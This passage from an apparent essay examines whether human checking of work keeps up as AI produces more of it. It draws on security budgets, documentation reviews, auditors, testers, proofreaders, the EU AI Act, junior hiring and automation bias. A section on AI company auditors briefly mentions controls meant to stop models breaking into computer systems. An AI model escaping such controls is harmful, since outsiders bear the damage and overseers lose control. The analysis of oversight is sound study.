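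Budgets give some idea of whether resources have kept up with the number of reported flaws. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reported in September that AI was the leading driver of new security spending. In the same month, ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026) reported that 38% of European IT professionals were seeing more attacks than a year earlier. If budgets are flat or falling while flaws and attacks increase, organisations have less money to deal with each one, even if they keep all their staff.

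These figures cover all of cybersecurity, including people who monitor networks, respond to attacks and write policies. Perhaps very few of them read code. An employer could hire more compliance staff and fewer code reviewers without changing the total, so the surveys are only weak evidence about the premise that employers cut separate checking roles. They are somewhat better evidence that the number of security staff is not growing nearly as fast as the number of known flaws.

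### Why checkers need documentation

Documentation includes manuals, installation instructions, reference pages for programmers and the comments inside code. It matters for checking because a checker has to know what the software was meant to do. For example, if a function returns a blank when someone enters February 30 as a date, a reviewer often can't tell from the code alone whether the blank is a fault or the intended result. The reviewer has to check whether the documentation specifies a blank or an error message.

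Poor documentation can also waste a checker's time. In April 2026, curl's team investigated several AI-assisted security reports and concluded that the real problem was unclear documentation, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for April 11. The team had to investigate each report to find this out.

The explanation that comes with a pull request has a similar purpose. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change arrives without reasons, adequate tests or a person responsible for it. Even a correct change is hard to review if nobody has explained why the project needs it. They also cite an analysis of 19,450 comments on agent-written pull requests, in which reviewers frequently raised documentation, among other subjects.

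Writing documentation is a way of finding mistakes. A technical writer who follows the installation steps will notice if one fails, and may discover that two settings contradict each other while trying to explain them. An AI agent that tries every step could find these problems too, but one that only summarises the code will describe whatever the code does, including its mistakes. The code and the documentation will agree, so a reviewer who compares them will find nothing wrong. Documentation is much more useful for checking if it records what people wanted the code to do, independently of what it does.

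### How much people edit what agents write

*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,997 documentation-related pull requests from GitHub repositories with more than 500 stars. AI agents wrote 1,478 of them and people wrote 519.

These numbers come from a public dataset with about five times as many agent-written pull requests as human-written ones, so agents would probably outnumber people in almost any category. The dataset also leaves out repositories that do not use agents. For both reasons, the numbers don't show that agents now write three-quarters of all documentation.

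Many of the pull requests turned out not to change any documentation files.

| Files changed | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only documentation files | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| Documentation and other files | 22.3% | 35.6% |
| No documentation files | 29.0% | 16.6% |

A documentation label on a change to working code could lead a reviewer to check it less closely than they should. But some of the 29% may have been labeled accurately, because the researchers identified documentation by file name and location. A pull request that only improved the explanatory comments in the code would count as changing no documentation.

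To measure how much people altered agents' work, the researchers found 119 files in which a person's edit followed an agent's, and compared the number of lines the agent had added with the number the person then deleted. The person deleted nothing in 41 files, some lines but no more than the agent had added in 61, and more than the agent had added in 17. Across the first two groups, 102 files in all, an average of 86.8% of the added lines remained, and in the median file almost all of them did.

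Yamasaki and colleagues treat how little people delete from agents' documentation as a reason to worry about how closely they examine it. It could be, but people also leave text alone when it is good. The study has no comparable figure for documentation written by people, and colleagues may delete just as little of each other's work. It also did not count what people added or what they wrote in review comments.

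The sample includes only files that a person edited after an agent had worked on them, so it could make human involvement look greater than it is. Later edits also do not show whether anyone read a page before the project accepted it. To find out how well people check this material, researchers would need to compare a sample of accepted pages with how the software behaves and count the errors.

### Jobs for technical writers

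AI could increase or reduce the number of technical writers. A company may need fewer if developers have AI agents draft the documentation, or it may keep them to check a much larger volume of text. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts technical writers separately from editors and proofreaders, but employment figures alone cannot show how much of any change is due to AI. Employment could also fall because software companies are hiring fewer people of every kind or have told programmers to write their own documentation.

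The timing of a decline in the number of technical writers would help narrow down the cause, as it did for proofreaders. If the decline began only after coding agents became common, and was steepest at the companies using them most, that would be good evidence that AI had contributed. Official projections are less useful here because they depend on assumptions about how employers will use the technology.

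Even if employment stayed stable, writers might check a smaller share of their pages, because agents could greatly increase the number of pages per writer. Researchers would therefore also need records of how many pages each writer is responsible for and how many of those the writer compares with the working software.

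## Which separate checking roles survive

Outside auditors of company accounts are as separate from the people whose work they check as newspaper copy editors are, yet every company listed on a US stock exchange still has one. Comparing auditors with software testers and proofreaders, two groups that fared worse, helps show which technical checking jobs are likely to be cut, as copy desks were.

### What keeps a checker employed

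An employer who considers only money will keep a separate checker when

E × D × s > W

E is the number of errors per year that the checker catches and nobody else would. D is the average damage one of those errors would do after release, s is the share of that damage borne by the employer, and W is the checker's annual cost.

Suppose a checker costs $100,000 and catches 50 errors that would each do $5,000 of damage, or $250,000 in total. An employer who would bear half of that damage saves $125,000 and keeps the checker, while one who would bear a tenth saves only $25,000 and cuts the job.

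Five conditions follow from this.

1. Who bears the cost of a missed error. If it falls mostly on the producer, s is high. If it falls on readers, users or strangers, s is low.
2. Whether buyers can see quality. Customers who can tell checked work from unchecked work can pay more for it or go elsewhere, which raises s.
3. Whether errors are cheap to repair after release. Quick repairs lower D.
4. Whether the law requires the check. A legal duty can preserve a job that fails the test above, because the employer then has to weigh W against the penalty for breaking the law.
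5. Who pays the checker. People whose income depends on the producer have a reason to find less, so this condition affects how well they check more than whether the job exists.

### Auditors of company accounts

Since the 1930s, US law has required listed companies to have independent accountants certify their accounts, but many hired auditors before they had to. The economist George Benston reported that about four-fifths of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had an auditor in 1926. Shareholders and lenders can't inspect the books themselves, so managers who want their money have a reason to hire somebody who can.

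Requiring a check by law may make it less informative. *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) examines British private companies after a change in the law made audits optional for many of them. Companies that kept their auditors tended to get better credit ratings, and those that dropped them worse ones. While every company had to have an audit, lenders could learn nothing from whether a company had one.

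The weak point of auditing is that companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and paying auditors. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client and set up a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect their work.

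The regulator's staff found that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so 46% isn't the share of accounts that were wrong. But the finding shows that a checking job can be very secure even though the depth of checking varies widely.

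*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives the clearest evidence on who should pay checkers. It reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in the second group were 80% less likely than those in the first to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

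The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered compared with the repeat measurements. But the law required an audit in both groups, and the auditors came from the same profession, so the large difference between the groups came from the terms on which the auditors worked.

Aircraft certification is a similar case. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees do many safety checks on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a committee of the House of Representatives criticised this arrangement in a 2020 report. It cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees in this role, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The checking roles had survived, and the dispute was about whether the people in them could object freely. Congress tightened the rules later that year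 but kept delegation, partly because the manufacturer employs many of the people who understand the aircraft best.

### Software testers

Microsoft's testers had no such legal protection. In July 2014 the company announced up to 18,000 job cuts, most of them in the phone business it had bought from Nokia. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Bloomberg around that time that it often made sense for developers to test and fix their own code. Some testers in the Windows group lost their jobs, and others became developers as the testing and development roles merged.

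The third condition, cheap repair, explains much of the change. When Microsoft sold software on discs, fixing a serious bug could mean sending out new discs or waiting for customers to install a fix. With online updates, the company can release a change to a small group, watch for crash reports and withdraw it within hours. From October 2014, volunteers in the Windows Insider programme also tried early versions. These practices reduce the number of errors that only a paid tester would catch, or the damage those errors do.

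This method failed in October 2018, when a Microsoft update deleted personal files from some users' computers. Volunteers had described the problem before the release, but Microsoft had missed their reports among the rest of the feedback. The company stopped distributing the update within days, and counted about one report of lost files for every 10,000 installations. Some of the files were hard to recover, although the faulty code was easy to fix. Nobody can tell from one incident whether the old test teams would have caught the bug.

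Software testing has survived as an occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted around 200,000 software quality assurance analysts and testers in 2023, far more than proofreaders. Independent checking is also still normal where a fault could kill people. The main standard for aircraft software, for example, requires somebody other than the author to do many of the checks on the most critical code. Microsoft's decision therefore seems to be good evidence only about products that a company can update cheaply.

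### Proofreaders

Proofreading is among the jobs that meet the conditions least. A misprint usually does little damage, readers bear most of the annoyance, a web page is easy to correct and no general law requires a proofreader. The number of proofreaders fell steeply, as expected, but their pay rose faster than other people's, according to Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture slides, *Expertise*.

| Change since 1980 | By 2000 | By 2018 |
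|---|---|---|
| Number of proofreaders | −17% | −60% |
| Employment in other occupations | +42% | +49% |
| Proofreaders' hourly pay | +22% | +44% |
| Hourly pay in other occupations | +13% | +20% |

If hours per person stayed the same, the total wages paid to proofreaders fell by about 42% between 1980 and 2018. Pay rose for those who remained, but not nearly enough to offset the lost jobs.

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) explain this combination in *Expertise* with a model in which every job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines can't. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining tasks are harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

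Autor and Thompson compared official US job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They scored the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised the words describing it were, and used a language model to match tasks that had only been reworded. Proofreaders' average score rose because low-scoring tasks disappeared. One of the lowest-scoring tasks in the 1977 description was placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board.

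According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog summary of the research, proofreaders used to compare a manuscript with the typesetter's version to find mistakes introduced during typesetting. Digital text made that comparison unnecessary, and the job moved closer to copy-editing.

So E fell partly because the production process had stopped making one kind of error, which left less to catch. That part of the decline had nothing to do with employers' willingness to pay for checking, and it is a more benign reason for losing checkers than tight budgets. Official figures may also overstate the decline because someone who has moved to mainly editing copy should be counted as an editor.

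Average pay could also have risen without anyone getting a raise, if the least experienced proofreaders lost their jobs first. Autor and Thompson looked for this effect across all occupations and found signs that both the mix of workers and the pay for a given worker had changed, but they couldn't reliably separate the two. They also acknowledge that employment could fall because more productive workers can meet the demand with fewer people, though their model assumes this doesn't happen. For proofreaders, this explanation seems at least as likely as a shortage of qualified people.

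The theory is still useful for thinking about people who check AI output. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) contrasts two kinds of clerk whose work computers transformed after 1980.

| Occupation | What computers took over | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly easier tasks, such as filing and arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly harder tasks, such as tracking stock and working out prices | −13% | +175% |

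AI could make checking either more or less expert work. If it handles formatting and obvious mistakes, the remaining reviewers will need to understand the difficult parts, and there may be fewer of them on higher pay. If it finds the deep flaws and people only confirm that a reported crash really happens, more people will be able to do the job, for lower pay. The experience of curl's maintainers points towards the first outcome, as with the accounting clerks, because deciding whether a plausible report described a real vulnerability took hours of expert work.

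### Where to expect the newsroom pattern

In newsrooms, employers cut separate checkers and let coverage and depth fall as output grew. The table applies the conditions to fact-checking and the three technical kinds of checking. It omits who pays because the producer normally does in all four cases.

| Kind of checking | Who bears the cost of a missed error? | Can buyers see quality? | Is repair cheap? | Does the law require a separate checker? | Should we expect the newsroom pattern? |
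|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fact-checking | Mostly readers; the publisher if someone sues | Rarely | Online, yes | No | Yes, it has already happened |
| Code review | The owner for outages; users for many other faults | They notice crashes but not hidden flaws | Often | Rarely | In coverage and depth, but not through cuts to a separate staff |
| Security review | Shared between the owner and users | Rarely | Not after a break-in | In some regulated industries | Partly |
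| Documentation | Mostly users and later programmers | Usually only after buying | Yes | For some products, such as machinery | Yes, and it is the likeliest of the technical three |

Code review has no large separate staff to cut, but an employer can stop requiring people to do it. The company that doubled its output began to approve some changes after only an AI review. Security specialists are easier to cut, but a serious breach can cost their employer a great deal, and the employer can't recall the attackers' copies of stolen data. Contracts can also require separate reviewers, as a law can. The payment card industry's security standard requires a reviewer other than the author where companies rely on people to review custom software.

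Judging from the conditions, documentation checking looks like the separate role most at risk of disappearing, though this is only a prediction. Poor instructions rarely cause a dramatic failure, and they waste the time of customers and of programmers who join later.

The best reason to expect the newsroom pattern in technical work is that employers can see only one side of the calculation. W appears in the budget every month, whereas E and D are guesses. One former research chief told Columbia Journalism Review that fact-checkers are "insurance" whose long-term value "the suits" don't see. Stephanie Fairyington of *Us Weekly* recalled an executive of the magazine's new owner boasting that he had run three websites for years without a fact-checker. The executive denied saying so. Such a record would look the same whether the sites made few mistakes or nobody kept track of them. Similarly,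 a software company that drops a review step and sees no outage the next month cannot tell from that whether its code has few mistakes or nobody has noticed them yet.

However, broken software often costs its owner a lot of money quickly. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. The firm sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that no second technician had reviewed the installation. Few mistakes in a magazine cost the publisher anything like that, and a software company knows exactly how much it lost in a bad outage.

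This is a good objection, but it is a stronger reason to expect checking to survive than to expect separate checkers to survive. An owner who fears an outage can buy automated tests or release changes gradually, as Microsoft did. The objection also applies only to faults that hurt the owner. When a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, airlines, hospitals and their customers suffered much of the harm. The analogy with newsrooms is therefore strongest for slow or hidden faults that hurt other people, such as security flaws, misleading documentation and code that will be hard to maintain, and weak for faults that stop the owner's own business.

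### Auditors and human overseers for AI

AI companies are about to get their own outside checkers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 4, 2026, gives the dates the White House announced for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
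| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

AI audits only partly resemble financial audits. The companies hire their own auditors, as Enron did. But the accord behind these dates is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company could drop its auditor without breaking a law. Financial auditors also work from detailed accounting rules that somebody else wrote. By contrast, the AI auditors are due to start a month before the companies have to settle their minimum standards, so the first ones may have to help define what they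 are checking.

The other conditions offer limited support. An AI company loses customers if its model is unreliable in daily use, but outsiders would bear most of the harm if the model broke into their systems. Buyers can't easily see how a model behaves in rare, dangerous situations. The company can quickly withdraw a faulty model from its own service, but it can't undo a break-in or recall copies that people have already downloaded. Unless the law requires audits, these auditors will probably last only as long as government and public attention does.

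A government body could inspect the auditors, as the accounting regulator does, but it would also need some independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's centre for AI standards had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An administration that wants a model released, or wants to punish its maker, might then be able to influence the people who assess it.

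Insurers might also pay for checking. Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to sell "Liability-as-a-Service", in which they guarantee the results of AI work and pay when it goes wrong. An insurer would lose money on every serious error its checkers missed, so it would have a strong reason to check accurately. But it would care only about harms it had to pay for, and it would struggle to price rare disasters for which there is no past data.

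The European Union's AI Act requires human checking of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

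The duty was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as machinery. The Act sets no general minimum for how many decisions a person must examine or how long each should take. An employer could therefore have an overseer who examines very few decisions and spends very little time on each.

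Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He would require an agency to show beforehand that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

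In an extreme example from American health insurance, ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna used software to select claims for rejection and that company doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up routine payments. If the figures are right, the doctors medically reviewed almost none of the claims they rejected.

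Required oversight can also work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. An algorithm gave them a risk score for each report, but for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

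The Allegheny staff had the details of the allegation and the family's records, so they could form their own view of a case. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors did not open the patients' files. A rule that only requires a human decision would count both as oversight. Regulators could tell them apart by recording the time spent on each case and having a second expert recheck a random sample, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

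## Whether people who stop producing can still check

The staff in Allegheny County could overrule a wrong risk score because they knew how to assess a report of neglect without one. The third premise of the argument about AI oversight is that people acquire this kind of competence by doing the work themselves. If so, checking could suffer in three ways as AI takes over production: new checkers might never learn the job, people who can check now might lose the skill, and even skilled people might check badly when they do little else. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in strength, and the first would take much longer than the others to affect oversight.

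### Learning to check by doing the work

Catalini and colleagues call the first problem the "missing junior loop". Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing routine work alongside experts, where they see both the expert's answer and which details the expert ignores. When an AI agent becomes cheaper than a junior employee, firms automate the routine work and junior staff lose that training.

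Their model treats experience, S, as a stock that grows through learning and shrinks through loss:

dS/dt = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1 − γ) − d × S

T_e is time spent in education, T_m is time on routine work and T_sim is time practising in simulations. σ measures how realistic the simulations are, from 0 to 1. γ measures how much theory matters compared with practice, δ is the speed of learning and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Because education and practice are multiplied together, education without practice produces no experience.

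Suppose theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5). If firms automate three-quarters of the routine work and nothing replaces it, new experience forms half as fast, and the stock of experience eventually settles at half its old level. Simulations could replace the lost practice, but if σ is 0.5, a trainee needs two hours of simulation for each lost hour of work.

The equation leaves out time spent checking. In this model, someone who reviews AI-written code for 40 hours a week and finds out which of it later fails gains no experience from doing so. Catalini and colleagues therefore assume, rather than derive, that people learn to check mainly by producing. They also have no measurements of γ or σ. The model makes the worry clear, but evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

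Their other mechanism, the "codifier's curse", affects existing experts. When a radiologist corrects an AI system's reading of an unusual scan, the correction becomes training data, so the next version will require less correction from her on scans of that kind. Refusing to take part gains her little, because another radiologist can supply the same correction and collect the fee.

This is less clearly harmful to oversight than the missing junior loop. The radiologist keeps her expertise, and the same corrections could help to train AI checkers. The harm would come mainly through pay and careers, because fewer people may spend ten years acquiring expertise if they expect it to lose its value quickly.

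### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The study followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It split occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, measured by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

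The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The 13% and 16% figures in earlier versions of the study came from a different calculation that adjusted for firm-wide changes. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The young workers' gap came mostly from reduced hiring, not from people leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

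This is the pattern we would expect from the missing junior loop, but the researchers don't attribute all of it to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the update, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that the estimates adjusted for firm-wide hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

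Government records show something similar. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The drop in hiring began immediately after the release, which is hard to attribute to AI because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months.

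The most serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs that AI can help with are largely the ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. High exposure to either AI or remote work, considered separately, predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

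A plausible reason is that juniors need supervision, which is harder to give at a distance. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their work, with the largest gains for younger staff. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) reports an estimate by New York Fed economists that remote work accounts for roughly 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic.

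Neither side has settled the matter. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still found a gap when they used Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work, and their series runs to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler's stops in 2025. One study also counts young employees, while the other measures the junior share of new hires. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that the remote-work study had only indirect measures of remote work and even weaker ones of AI use. He also doubts that AI is the cause, and said employers mostly use it as an excuse for not hiring.

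The supply of future checkers depends less on why junior hiring fell than on whether the decline lasts. A programmer who was not hired in 2024 will not be a senior reviewer in 2034, whether the reason was AI, remote work or interest rates. But the remedy depends on the cause. Better supervision of remote staff could repair much of the damage if remote work is to blame, but would do little if AI has taken over the tasks juniors used to learn from.

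Employers' stated plans suggest AI will matter more from now on. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked a random half to imagine needing standardised work and the other half to imagine needing work that requires judgement. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. So beginners may still find jobs, but the simple tasks they used to start with are the most likely to go. Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff, though by less than that of beginners, whereas the researchers had predicted that firms would want more of them to supervise AI.

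Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company has filled a smaller share of its technical posts with juniors while its use of AI agents has grown. They also calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures from the full report showing that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. But the company tripled in size, so if its technical staff grew at the same rate, it ended with about twice as many juniors as it started with. Anthropic is also a fast-growing company that sells AI tools, so it is not much of a guide to other employers.

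### How fast the supply would shrink

Even a large fall in hiring reduces the number of qualified people slowly. Suppose a profession has 1,000 reviewers, and each year 5% of them leave and 50 newcomers replace them. If only 25 newcomers join each year instead, the number of reviewers after t years is 500 + 500 × 0.95^t.

| Years after the fall in newcomers | Qualified reviewers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 975 |
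| 3 | 929 |
| 10 | 799 |
| 20 | 679 |

A fifth of the reviewers are gone after ten years and about a third after twenty. If the number of newcomers fell by only 19%, about 924 reviewers would remain after ten years. In practice the decline would start later than the table shows, because a junior takes several years to become a competent reviewer. The average experience of the remaining staff might rise for a while.

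Coverage can fall much faster. If output triples in a year and the same reviewers read no more than before, the share they cover falls to a third of what it was. At the company that doubled its output per developer, human review coverage fell markedly in little more than a year, and this didn't require anyone to become less skilled. Any decline in human checking seen today is therefore almost certainly due to volume or company policy, not a shortage of trained people.

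The slow decline is also slow to reverse. If, after ten years, the profession went back to 50 newcomers a year, it would have only about 880 reviewers ten years later.

Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers within a few years. If they are right, the missing junior loop matters much less, because only 7% of the reviewers in this example would have left after three years, and AI systems might take over much of the checking before the shortage became serious. The loop would matter most if AI could replace juniors but then took decades to become a trustworthy checker.

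### Do experienced checkers get worse?

Skill loss among existing checkers could happen much sooner, and the most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without the AI in the three months after.

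The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network). Two of the researchers told *GI & Hepatology News*, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the result surprised them partly because every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

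The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The doctors also found adenomas in only about 25% of the examinations in which they used the AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before, which suggests a change in the patients or the working conditions rather than a simple loss of skill. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats the result as a reason for further research, not as an established effect.

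*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
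|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall of six percentage points, as in Poland, would have made that ratio about 0.73, just outside the interval. The Norwegian result is therefore fairly good evidence against an effect that large, at least over a few months. But the AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, and perhaps they never came to rely on it.

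The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI's help. Without it, they did about as well after an average of 17 months as they had at the start, once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors (odds ratio 1.03). One might expect beginners to improve in that time. Either practice makes little difference to polyp detection at this stage, or the AI kept them from learning. The trial cannot show which, because it had no group of beginners who worked without AI throughout.

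All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, so the studies show how help with finding faults affects people but provide little evidence about people who have stopped producing. Airline pilots are a closer match, since the autopilot does most of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures, and those who let their minds wander while the automation was flying did worst. This is a bad sign for checking, which depends much more on that kind of thinking than on manual skill.

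For programming, the most relevant study is about gaining skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because people who wrote the code themselves ran into more errors and had to work out the causes.

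Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. People who had it write all the code, or kept asking it to fix their errors, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, scored 65% or more. These groups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have scored better however they used the assistant.

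The experiment is good evidence that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it. But it lasted only about an hour, the quiz came straight afterwards, and participants did not review anyone else's code. A programmer who uses Trio through an AI agent for a year might catch up or fall further behind, and nobody has run an experiment long enough to find out.

### Checking all day

Even people who keep their skills may not use them well when their job is to watch a machine. Psychologists began studying this long before generative AI and have found three separate problems.

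**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor the gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that announced most of the events they were watching for. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

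Experts are less prone to this, but still susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. Skill apparently protects people against bad suggestions, which is a reason to worry about losing it. Teaching people how AI systems work and fail doesn't seem to be enough, since Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous advice misled doctors who had received such training.

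People can also wrongly reject good output. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 92%. Many of the doctors evidently saw a better answer than their own and did not recognise that it was better.

**Declining vigilance** is a loss of attention over time. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) by having servicemen watch a clock hand that moved in small steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Reading code is much more interesting than watching a clock, so these figures probably don't apply to code review. The closest evidence from software is the rise in approvals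 as reviewers gained experience with agents' changes, though better code could partly explain that rise.

The **rare-target effect** may be the most important of the three for AI, because faults should become rarer as AI systems improve. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The pictures stayed equally difficult, and only the share containing a tool changed. The miss rates in the table come from the paper, and the other columns apply those rates to 1,000 items.

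| Items with a fault | Share of faults missed | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

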